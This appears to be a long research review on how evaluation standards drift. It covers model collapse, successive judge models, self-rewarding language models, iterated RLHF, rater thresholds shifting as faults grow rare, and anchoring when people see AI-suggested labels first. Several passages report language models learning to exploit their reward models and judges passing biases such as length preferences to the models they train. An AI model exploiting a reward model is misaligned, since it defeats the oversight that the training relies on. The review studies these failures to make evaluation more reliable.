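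Whether the original human data stay in the training set makes a large difference. Take the simplest possible model, one that estimates a single average from a batch of examples and then generates the next batch around its estimate. Call the expected squared error of the first estimate V. If each generation trains only on the newest batch, it adds another V, and the tenth generation has an error of 10V. If each generation trains on all the batches so far, the newest makes up only 1/g of the data in generation g. Its error therefore shrinks by a factor of g when it enters the estimate, and by g² once squared:

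error in generation g = V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

The tenth generation now has an error of about 1.55V, and the error in later generations never exceeds π²/6 × V, or about 1.64V. The factor π²/6 appears in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast in experiments across a range of model sizes and architectures. Replacing the real data with synthetic data led towards collapse, while adding synthetic data to the real data avoided it.

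Researchers disagree about how much real data a chain needs to avoid model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. *Position* (2025) argues that such a share is sufficient but not necessary, so collapse need not follow even when the real share shrinks to zero. In the averaging example, the real share falls to a tenth by the tenth generation, and the error stays bounded. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since researchers use "model collapse" in at least eight senses.

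The averaging example includes only noise, and bias is harder to contain. Keeping the old verdicts greatly slows the drift that bias causes, but does not stop it. Suppose the evaluators' pass mark again starts at 70, and each successor learns from equal batches of verdicts by all earlier evaluators but ends up two points below their average pass mark. The tenth successor's pass mark is then about 64, compared with 50 if each learns only from its predecessor, and the hundredth successor's is about 60.

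Another safeguard is to select what the next generation learns from. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten generations, each time fine-tuning the same starting model on the previous generation's texts. They tracked how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without selection, this consistency rose for about three generations and then fell well below its peak. Discarding the 30% of texts that a separate, larger model scored lowest sustained the consistency, but discarding 30% at random did not. They used small models from 2023 and only five runs per condition, so their claim to have confirmed all of their predictions deserves caution. The experiment also kept its evaluator fixed. If the evaluator had learned from the chain too, its standard for a good text could have shifted along with the texts.

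### From texts to verdicts

When language models retell a story down a chain, each model gets hundreds of words from the one before it. An evaluator passes on verdicts, and a pass or a fail gives the next evaluator almost no information about the reasons behind it. Results from this telephone game are therefore not enough on their own to show that evaluation standards drift in the same way.

For the result to carry over, a new evaluator would have to take its standard largely from its predecessor's output, through training or by reading earlier verdicts before giving its own. Each generation would also have to lean in much the same direction. When Perez and colleagues alternated two models in one chain, the attractor often, but not always, lay between the positions of the two models on their own, so the effect of mixing judges would be hard to predict. Finally, there would have to be little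 outside influence, such as fresh human labels, to pull the standard back.

The instructions would matter too. A judge told to fail any answer containing a false date has about as little freedom as a model told to *rephrase* a text, while a judge asked only whether an answer is good has as much as a model told to *continue* one. If the analogy holds, standards should drift fastest under vague rubrics and on qualities where training has given models a strong, uniform preference, though none of these experiments tested that.

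Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, came closer, because their models passed on verdicts. Each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played a long line of listeners with different tastes. Every listener saw the titles of the same 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, the listeners could also see how many recommendations each song had already received. Seeing these counts significantly changed the recommendations of all 13 models. Models that score higher on a general capability index were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to a benchmark from an earlier experiment with people, though that experiment used real music and a different task.

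This makes it plausible that current models give weight to earlier verdicts when they can see them. But no one retrained a model, and the counts showed which songs were popular, not what standard a song had to meet. The chains also behaved differently from the telephone game, where texts that started far apart ended up alike. Hashemi and colleagues ran each condition eight times with the same songs and the same model, and the runs ended up with different favourites. When listeners could see the counts and the most recommended songs were listed first, the choices of the first 30 listeners predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent listeners did, for every model. When judges can see earlier verdicts, their own may therefore depend heavily on who judged first.

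## Judge models retrained as the models they judge improve

Developers retrain judge models mainly because the answers the judges grade keep changing. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical routine for a recommendation system. At each major update, experts label recent outputs and the developers compare those labels with the judge's verdicts. If the two differ substantially, the developers fine-tune the judge on the new labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that collects about 300 human labels a week and retrains its judge when the judge's agreement with people declines.

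In both of these systems the new judge learns from fresh human labels. Other developers have the model produce the labels itself.

### Old judges and new answers

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues measured how a judge performs when better models are released. They used mathematics competition problems and multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, all with known answers. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, four older or smaller models got 17% to 26% of their attempts right, and five newer or larger ones got 42% to 50%. The researchers treated the weaker group as existing models and the stronger group as new releases.

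Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. It earned a point only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The researchers trained each judge on explanations and verdicts written by GPT-4o. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learns to imitate explanations that reached the right verdict. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favor the good explanation in each pair over the bad one, without a separate reward model. A third method combined the two.

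The table shows the DPO results on mathematics questions that the judges had not met in training.

| Judge's base model | Trained on answers from | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older models | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| | Newer models | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| | Older, then newer | 40.1% | 37.2% |
| Ministral 8B | Older models | 56.4% | 54.9% |
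| | Newer models | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| | Older, then newer | 55.3% | 54.8% |
| Mistral 24B | Older models | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| | Newer models | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| | Older, then newer | 66.8% | 66.1% |

Singh and colleagues call a judge future-proof if it does as well on newer models' answers as on the older ones it trained on. None of their judges did, and accuracy on the mathematics fell by about 1 to 6 points across the three base models and three recipes. But the base models did 3 to 5 points worse on the newer answers even before any judge training, so part of the fall may be only because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

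A fairer comparison tests both judges on the same newer answers. Judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gain was small when the recipe was supervised fine-tuning alone. On the multiple-choice questions, the gains were 1 to 4 points.

The researchers also tested backward compatibility, or how well a judge trained on newer answers grades older ones. It scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than a judge trained on the older answers. They conclude that a retrained judge can replace an old one with little loss.

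Unfamiliar questions hurt accuracy more than unfamiliar answers did. The Mistral judge trained on newer answers was right on 79% of fresh answer pairs when it had seen the question in training, and on 70% when it had not.

### Updating a judge instead of replacing it

Developers can also keep the old judge and train it further. Singh and colleagues gave the DPO judges trained on older answers one more pass of training on newer answers. This is the closest their study comes to a chain of judges, because each retrained judge starts from the old judge's weights.

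The updated Llama judge improved on both older and newer answers. The updated Mistral and Ministral judges became slightly worse on older answers, and on newer ones the Mistral judge gained less than a point while the Ministral judge did not improve. Singh and colleagues report that for these two models, training a new judge from scratch had almost no remaining advantage on newer answers, but their accuracy table shows an advantage of 3.7 points for Mistral and 4.3 for Ministral. The gap between a judge's accuracy on older and newer answers did shrink, but for Ministral only because the judge got worse on the older ones.

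Under a second setting, which held the judges less tightly to their starting point, the updated Mistral judge scored 62.4% on the newer answers, down from 65.4% before the update. It improved on questions it had trained on, so it may have learned those questions more than it learned to judge.

### What equal accuracy can hide

The study compares how often two judges are right. They can be right equally often on different items, so the comparison does not show whether a retrained judge keeps its old standard.

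When tested on older answers, the Mistral judge trained on older answers was right on 68.6% of pairs and the one trained on newer answers on 66.3%. If the newer judge made all the old judge's mistakes and a few more, their verdicts would differ on only 2.3% of pairs. If they never failed on the same pair, their verdicts would differ on about 65%. The published accuracies are consistent with any figure in this range. Finding out how much the verdicts changed would require comparing them pair by pair and checking whether the changes favour one kind of answer, such as longer ones.

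The design also leaves little room for a standard to drift. Every question has a known answer, and both judges trained on labels that came from those answers, not from an earlier judge. The instructions told the judges to ignore style and length. The results are good evidence that a judge's skill goes out of date, and they describe how. The study did not test how a judge's taste changes when it has to decide whether an answer is helpful or clear enough.

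### Iterated training from preferences

Developers also repeat RLHF in rounds, retraining the reward model on new preferences so that the language model cannot keep exploiting the reward model's gaps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines which ways of doing this work best.

They used a *gold scorer*, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human labelers. The reward models they trained were a hundred times smaller, with 70 million. Each of four rounds went as follows:

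1. The latest language model writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold scorer picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers train a new reward model, always from the same starting point, on some combination of the preference data collected so far.
4. They train the language model to score well on the newest reward model or on a combination of them, with a small penalty for moving away from where it started.

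They then checked the result against the gold scorer, using 2,000 instructions held back from training.

For step 3, they compared keeping only the newest preferences, pooling all of them, and sampling from every round so that the total stayed the same size. Pooling did best, followed by sampling, which was slightly ahead of using only the newest data. All three did far better than a single round, in which the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point.

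Pooling also gives the reward model up to four times as much data by the last round. Sampling keeps examples from every round without that extra data, and it helped only a little. This suggests that the amount of data mattered more than keeping examples from earlier rounds, and Wolf and colleagues explain the result the same way.

For step 4, they tried the newest reward model alone, the average score from all the reward models, the lowest score from any of them, and a single model made by averaging their weights. With the small reward models, none of the combinations clearly beat the newest one alone. By the fourth round, the average and lowest scores from 160-million-parameter reward models gave results close to those from pooling.

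Restarting from the original language model in every round was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the previous round's language model, later rounds failed to repair a model that had learned to exploit its reward model by the second round.

In the best set-up, the reward models came closer to the gold scorer each round. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and a small gap remained whichever set-up the researchers used. They measured part of this gap by rescaling both sets of scores to the same average and spread, then comparing the two distributions. Like comparing answers with each other, that method can't detect a uniform change in leniency.

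Wolf and colleagues also consider whether repeated retraining must converge. A reward model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on answers optimized against it gives back the same reward model. Earlier research proved that repeated retraining converges steadily to a stable reward model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, so convergence isn't guaranteed.

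These results are encouraging, but they depend on a gold scorer that labels every round and never changes. Old preferences therefore stay correct, and pooling them can only help. If each round's labels came from the previous reward model, pooling would preserve the early judges' mistakes along with their standard. Pooling should still slow any drift, as it did in the pass-mark example, but this experiment can't show by how much.

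### Models that train on their own verdicts

In 2024, two groups of researchers removed most of the outside labels. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on a public collection of conversations. In each round, the model made up new prompts, wrote several answers to each and scored them by following written judging instructions. DPO on the resulting preferences produced the next model, which repeated the process.

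If M₁ is the first model that can both answer and judge, M₂ trains on M₁'s preference judgments and M₃ on M₂'s. This is the transmission chain from the mathematical model, with a language model as the learner. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the same sequence to reasoning, with the model judging individual steps.

A theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), analyzes a simpler version in which a model's score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it. Training then aims to double the gap between two answers' scores. If it hits that target exactly, it squares the odds between them. For example, if a model writes answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, the odds go from 1.5 to 1 to 2.25 to 1.

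| Round | Odds of A over B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 2 | 5.06 | 84% |
| 3 | 25.6 | 96% |

After three rounds, a mild preference has become near certainty. Without any new information from outside, the model has improved if A was the better answer and become confidently wrong if B was. The result depends entirely on which answer the first model favoured, much as chains of learners who pick the most probable hypothesis exaggerate their prior.

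The judges in Yuan and colleagues' experiment followed written instructions rather than simply scoring their own fluency, and the evidence for them is better. The judge's agreement with human rankings of paired answers rose from 78.7% for M₁ to 81.7% for M₃. Yuan and colleagues call this a kind of virtuous circle, though they expect the improvement to level off.

This experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of drift because it compares three generations of a judge with human rankings, and the results suggest that the judge improved. But the preferences trained the model to write answers, so its judging changed only as a side effect. Rankings also don't show which answers are good enough to pass, so the judge could have become more accurate in every generation while also becoming more lenient.

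A later method trains the model's judging directly. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) therefore adds a third role, the *meta-judge*. The model writes answers, judges them, and then compares its own judgments and picks the better ones. The next judge is trained on those choices.

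This training raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, from 22.9% to 39.4%. Wu and colleagues also found that the judge's verdicts correlated better with those of people and of GPT-4. They had to add a control on length, because training on AI feedback kept making answers longer. The model's own judge did not correct this bias, and the researchers did so only because they already knew to look for it.

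### A judge that liked short texts

An experiment in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) shows how such a bias gets from a judge's labels into a model. Qian wanted a small Chinese language model to write less like a machine, with fewer stock phrases and repetitions. He first tested the judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 16 pairs with known answers, and it got all of them right. Two separate copies of the judge then compared each pair of texts, one seeing them in the reverse order, and Qian trained the model only on pairs where the copies agreed.

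The first run used 89 pairs. In 24 new comparisons with the untrained model, the trained model won 18, lost 2 and tied 4, and it stopped repeating itself. When Qian trained on 240 pairs instead, the median length of the model's texts fell to 75 characters, compared with 237 for the untrained model, although the prompts asked for about 300.

The cause was that the judge had preferred the shorter text in 68% of the pairs. No single choice was obviously wrong, since a short text is often more natural, but DPO trained the model to make its texts shorter in general. Training on pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters still shortened the texts, because a conversational style tends to be brief. Qian partly fixed the problem by adding a term that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred texts. Median length recovered to 156 characters, with a win rate of 77%.

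The judge here favoured shorter text, while the feedback in Wu and colleagues' loop pushed towards longer text. Developers therefore can't correct for AI judges with one standard adjustment, and have to measure each judge's bias. Qian found this judge's bias because he had set a limit on text length in advance. The win rates would not have revealed it reliably, because the same judge awarded them and shared the preference that had shaped the model. Qian says he has not confirmed that the judge agrees with human preference, because he had too few human comparisons to detect anything but an extreme preference.

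His five versions are different training recipes, not generations. He never retrained the judge, so the experiment shows a bias passing once from a judge to a model, but not the bias growing as it passes to the next judge.

### How much of "meta-evaluation drift" anyone has measured

Ulurmak and Kurban use the term *meta-evaluation drift* for that further step. They warn that when language models evaluate other models' evaluations, the system can become internally consistent while moving away from human judgment. A shared preference, such as fluency over accuracy, could grow at each level instead of being corrected. Agreement among the judges would then not be evidence that they are right, because they would share the same error.

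Researchers have repeatedly found that judge models respond to the order, length and style of answers, and that some favour text resembling their own. Qian's experiment and the lengthening answers in Wu and colleagues' loop show that these preferences can pass to a model trained on the judge's verdicts. Ulurmak and Kurban claim that the preferences also accumulate from one judge to the next, but they cite surveys and studies of judge reliability and offer no measurement of their own. The self-rewarding results lean the other way, since the judge's agreement with people rose over the few rounds that anyone checked.

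No published experiment appears to have trained judges on earlier judges' verdicts for three or more generations and tested each generation against held-out human labels. The warning is plausible, and the mathematical model gives a mechanism for it, but how fast judges drift in practice is unknown.

Such an experiment need not take much computing time. Four rounds of Wolf and colleagues' procedure took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, plus about 18 for scoring. To adapt it into a first test, researchers could use the gold scorer only to measure the result after the first round, and let the previous round's reward model choose between the answers. A second set of chains, with the gold scorer still choosing, would show how much of any change came from judges learning from judges. In every round, the researchers would need to record verdicts on a fixed set of answers, including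 many borderline ones, and report the direction of any changes. A final version would replace the gold scorer with people, whose own standards would have to stay constant.

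## Raters who see more faults as faults become rare

When people judge successive versions of a model, the model's improvement can itself change their standard. Raters see fewer faults as the model gets better, and when something becomes rare, people often start counting more things as examples of it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested this in seven studies and named the effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. *Prevalence* is the share of items that belong to the category people are looking for. In these experiments, a single person's *threshold*, the point on a scale at which the verdict changes, moves within one session, and no evaluator learns from another.

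### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first study, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The colours ran in 100 small steps from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the scale throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then 40%, 28% and 16% in successive runs of 50, and 6% for the last 650. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right.

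The students who saw a stable mix gave the same answers at the end as at the start. Those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

Four more dot studies varied the procedure. In Study 2, the researchers told students that blue dots were going to become less common. In Study 3, they asked one group to give the same answer whenever a dot came up again, and also offered another group a $10 bonus for its five most consistent members. Study 4 compared a gradual fall in blue dots with a sudden drop from 50% to 6%. Study 5 raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%.

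Study 6 used 60 computer-generated faces that ranged from not threatening to very threatening. In Study 7, students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected short proposals for experiments. Online raters had already scored the proposals, and their average scores served as the scale. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

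| Study | People | Items each judged | Change in prevalence | Size of shift (coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots | Blue falls from 50% to 6% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | Same, with a warning | 21.7 |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | Same, no extra instruction | 22.0 |
| | | | Same, with a request for consistency | 27.8 |
| | | | Same, with the request and a bonus | 15.3 |
| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | Gradual fall | 15.9 |
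| | | | Abrupt fall | 15.3 |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | Blue rises from 6% to 50% | −8.1 |
| 6 | 48 | 800 faces | Threatening faces fall from 50% to 6% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 84 | 240 proposals | Unethical proposals fall from 33% to 4% | 5.1 |

The coefficient measures how much more the link between an item's position on the scale and people's answers changed over the session than in the stable group. It does not convert into percentage points, and coefficients are safest to compare only within a study. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero in every row.

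Study 3 is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with better instructions. The bonus reduced the coefficient by about 30%, but the request for consistency alone was associated with a larger shift than no request. In Study 5, the shift went the other way, and people called fewer dots blue once blue dots had become common. A rater could therefore become more lenient after moving to harder prompts that bring out more faults.

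The samples were small, and all the participants were students at one university. Study 7 is the closest to judging AI outputs because participants had to read a text and compare it with a norm. It also had one of the larger samples.

### Why the mix matters

One explanation is *range-frequency theory*, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. According to the theory, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and partly by how it ranks among them:

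judgment = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (share of items that rank lower)

Suppose that position and rank have equal weight, that colours run from 0 (purple) to 100 (blue), and that a person calls a dot blue when the judgment exceeds 0.5. When the colours are evenly spread, a dot at 40 has a position of 0.40 and a rank of 0.40, so the person calls it not blue. When 94% of the dots come from the purple half, the same dot ranks above 75% of them. Its judgment rises to about 0.58, so the person calls it blue. The boundary has moved from 50 to about 35, although the person judges in the same way.

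Levari tested this account in 2022 by extending the range of the rare category as it became rarer, which reduced or removed the shift. A 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports two more replications with colours, in which range-frequency theory could predict the size and timing of the shift. People also rated the similarity of colours differently when 90% came from one category, even without being asked to sort them into categories. This suggests that the change affects how things look to people as well as which word they choose.

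### How large and how general the shift is

Sean Devine, Nathalie Germain and two colleagues (2022) showed 419 young women computer-generated female bodies and asked whether each was overweight. As the share of thin bodies shown to one group rose from 50% to 94%, those women became more likely to judge ambiguous bodies overweight.

In 2024, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats recent psychology experiments, ran the study again with 201 women. The effect pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant, which Clearer Thinking attributed to the study's design. The researchers had set the line between "thin" and "overweight" at a body mass index (weight relative to height squared) of about 20, so the bodies that people disagreed about all counted as overweight and almost disappeared as the share of thin bodies rose. The table gives the share of "overweight" answers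 for those bodies over the last 200 trials.

| Body mass index | Original, more thin bodies | Original, stable mix | Replication, more thin bodies | Replication, stable mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.4 | 25% | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| 25.4 | 28% | 22% | 34% | 25% |
| 27.4 | 44% | 35% | 43% | 36% |
| 29.6 | 54% | 52% | 69% | 53% |
| 31.8 | 61% | 57% | 60% | 59% |

Averaged over the five bodies, the gap between the groups is about 7 points in the original data and nearly 8 in the replication. The replication therefore looks more like an experiment that was too small than evidence against the hypothesis. However, its figures for the group that saw more thin bodies come from only 204 judgments, and a comparison at the end of the session cannot rule out a difference that was there at the start.

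It is less clear whether everyone shifts in this way. Devine, Neumann and colleagues, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, found a smaller effect in older adults than in younger ones, for both colours and ethical judgments, partly because older people tended to repeat their previous answer. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, argue that the effect may depend on social expectations, since it appears in judgments of women's body size but not men's. The study of men that they cite only partly supports this contrast. According to its title, changes in the number of muscular bodies biased young men's judgments, but changes in the number of thin ones did not.

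Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network with a short-term memory on labelled numbers, evenly mixed at first and then 90% from one category. On an uneven test set, it caught only 61% of the items in the rarer category. They interpret this as a shift in the opposite direction from people's. But they appear to have assigned labels partly at random near the boundary. By their formula, a network whose boundary had not moved would catch only about 60%, so the result may show no shift.

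### Rare targets that people miss

Research on visual search had long found the opposite. Radiologists looking for tumours and security officers looking for weapons miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and well under 1% of cases in cancer screening or baggage checks contain one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, notes that lowering prevalence alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%. In this *low-prevalence effect*, people can still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but they want more evidence before they report one and may stop searching sooner.

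Rare faults could thus lead a rater to flag more borderline cases or fewer. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), who came from both research traditions, suspected that feedback explained the difference. Search experiments usually tell people after each answer whether they were right, and Levari's studies had not.

People judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In each half, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Once blue dots were rare, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue when they had feedback, including some of the bluest, and more dots blue when they didn't. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, had the same results, except that people who had feedback in the first half did not expand the category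 in the second, apparently because they kept the caution they had just learned.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that the two conditions give people different things to monitor. Suppose a rater misses 10% of faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

| Out of 100 items | 50 faulty | 10 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Items the rater flags | 50 | 18 |
| Faulty items missed | 5 | 1 |
| Sound items wrongly flagged | 5 | 9 |

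A rater who gets no feedback notices only that their flags have fallen from 50 to 18, may suspect that their attention has lapsed, and starts flagging more. If the rater does get feedback, they learn that nine in ten of their errors are now false alarms and start flagging less.

Later experiments support the second half of this account better than the first. Fingerprint examiners missed more rare targets when they had feedback, but showed no shift without it. Caruso and colleagues report the same result for blood cells, with both experts and novices. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, the reversal without feedback was too weak to be statistically significant. Without feedback, the bias towards missing rare targets seems to disappear fairly reliably, but the opposite bias appears mainly when people sort single items along a simple scale.

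Knowing how common targets are can also affect raters' judgments. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students had feedback only during practice, but the experimenters announced the share of cancerous cells before each block. When that share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Levari's students had also heard that targets would become rarer, but not how rare. An exact figure may have the same effect as feedback, because people can infer from it that most of their doubtful cases are probably not targets.

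Majority voting made this worse. Voting corrects individual errors only when most raters are right. If each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of missing a fault, the majority misses it about 65% of the time.

### When the outputs come from a model

Raters who look for flaws in AI outputs should be subject to both effects, but this is an inference, since there appears to be no direct test on such raters. A rater who sees one answer at a time, hears nothing about past verdicts and does not know the current flaw rate is in much the same position as Levari's students, so their threshold for calling something a flaw should fall as the model improves. A rater who searches a long program for one bug, or whose verdicts the platform checks against known answers, is closer to the baggage screener and may miss a larger share of the flaws as they become rare.

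The nearest evidence concerns faults in academic prose. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), four people marked the same 151 passages and found 42, 7, 40 and 12 straw men, meaning arguments against a position that nobody holds. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.10 and 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-6 models agreed with them about as well as the four agreed with one another. In an informal check for drift in labels of annoying passages, one person's rate showed no net change, although they felt increasingly annoyed. Another's rate was higher in a second batch, which had a larger share of recent papers, though the prevalence account predicted a lower rate. Two people are too few to settle whether standards drift. But replacing one of the four raters with another could change the recorded rate of straw men sixfold, far more than the shifts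 in the body-image data.

### An improvement that vanishes from the record

Suppose the severity of flaws in a model's outputs follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rater flags every output above 1.28, which is 10% of them. The developers then improve the model, which lowers the average to −0.5 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

If the threshold stays at 1.28, it is now 1.78 standard deviations above the average, and the rater flags 3.8% of outputs. If the rater still flags 10%, the threshold must have fallen to 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78. The developers then see a 10% flaw rate both before and after, so their records don't show the improvement. The rater would previously have passed more than six in ten of the outputs flagged at the lower threshold.

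| What the rater does after the improvement | Threshold | Recorded flaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flags as large a share as before | 0.78 | 10% |
| Lowers the threshold half as far | 1.03 | 6.3% |
| Keeps the threshold fixed | 1.28 | 3.8% |
| Raises it, as in the low-prevalence effect | 1.53 | 2.1% |

A rater who flags a constant 10% is an extreme case. In the experiments, people's answers barely moved on clear cases and shifted only on ambiguous ones, so the second row is probably more realistic than the first. In the second row, the developers would see a smaller improvement than they had made, and in the last row they would see a larger one. They cannot tell from the flaw rates alone which row applies. They would need some way to check the rater's threshold, such as having the rater mark old outputs again.

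The threshold can also keep falling. After three such improvements, a rater who always flags 10% of outputs would have a threshold of −0.22, which is below the average severity of the original model's outputs. That rater would now flag 59% of the original outputs. A rater who kept the original threshold would flag only 0.3% of the newest model's outputs. A lower threshold may be right for a better model, but a developer who compares flaw rates across versions assumes it has not changed.

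The shift can pass to the next generation of evaluators through training. An output with a severity of 1.0 passes before the first improvement and fails after it. A reward model trained on verdicts from both periods gets contradictory labels for equally good outputs, while one trained only on recent verdicts learns the lower threshold. A judge model that sees each output with no record of the others can't shift in response to the mix of outputs as people do, but it can still learn a shifted threshold from the human labels it was trained on.

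### Controlling what raters see

Because warnings and bonuses did not stop the shift, several proposed remedies instead change the items that raters see. Lyu and colleagues suggest adding cases with known answers to an expert's normal work and giving immediate feedback on them. This adds to the workload, and they note that nobody yet knew how well occasional feedback would work.

Epping and colleagues tested a version of the idea on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Other images had known answers and were used to give feedback and determine rewards. Cancerous cells made up 20% of these feedback images in some contests and 50% in others. With the 50% feedback images, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead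 of a yes or no also reduced misses, and adjusting the pooled probabilities for their remaining bias helped further. Neural networks trained on the corrected labels were better at detecting the rare cells in new images.

A developer could do something similar by mixing flawed older outputs from a fixed set into each batch, so that raters see roughly the same share of faults whichever model they are judging. The developer would exclude these outputs from the new model's flaw rate, and would have to add more of them as the model improved to keep the overall share constant. The share chosen also matters. In the contests, changing the share of positives among the feedback images changed people's labels for other images, even though the true mix of those images had stayed the same. If a developer used more known flaws with one version of a model than with the next, that alone could move the raters'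 threshold, and the shift would appear in the record as a difference between the models.

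## Human raters who see an AI's answer first

In Levari's experiments, people's thresholds moved because the mix of items changed. A rater's judgment can also shift because the rater has seen an AI's answer first. Developers and researchers often have a language model label items and then ask people to check the labels, a practice called *pre-annotation*. Although a person approves every label, people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. The approved labels may therefore reflect the model's standard as well as the raters'.

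### Labelling with and without suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how far seeing an AI's answer first moves human labels. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 people hired online. The main texts were 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had written 20 labels for them, such as "Family & Friends" as a motive for getting vaccinated. Annotators could give a quote several labels or none.

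Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it. A control group worked without AI suggestions. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which they were free to ignore. One group saw the suggested labels listed in a line of text. Another saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI. The third saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the answer form.

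The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also applied. The ranges cover the three kinds of help.

| Annotators who had to apply a label | Working alone | After seeing GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The three kinds of help differed by at most six points under majority voting, so telling people that the suggestions came from an AI can't have made much difference. Highlighting the labels in advance produced the most unanimous verdicts. When the suggestions came from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, the majority applied 65% of them.

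Majority voting did not protect the labels, because all five annotators saw the same suggestion. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of applying some label without a suggestion and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested. The chance that at least three of the five apply it then rises from 32% to 84%. Voting thus strengthens a bias the annotators share, as it did with the rare cancerous cells.

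Pre-annotation is usually meant to save time, but here it saved none. Annotators spent 54 seconds on a quote when they worked alone, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds with Llama's. Part of the increase may come from an extra question that asked how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with help also said they understood the task better and felt more confident. They did no better or worse on the test questions Schroeder and colleagues had hidden among the quotes. However, those questions used quotes on which nearly everyone agreed, so they did not test whether people judged ambiguous quotes any better.

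The shift was large enough to change what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Without help, the label for people who based their vaccine decision on data applied to 4 of the 200 quotes, fewer than any other personal motive. With GPT-4's text suggestions, it applied to 19 and tied for second place.

### Why the model's score goes up

Schroeder and colleagues then asked what happens when someone uses such labels to test the model that suggested them. The loop has five steps:

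1. The model suggests labels for each item.
2. People see the suggestions and keep most of them.
3. The researchers take the majority's labels as the *ground truth*, meaning the answers they treat as correct.
4. They compare the model's original labels with the ground truth. Many match because they came from the model in the first place.
5. The model gets a high score, which encourages people to trust its suggestions and to train other models on the labels.

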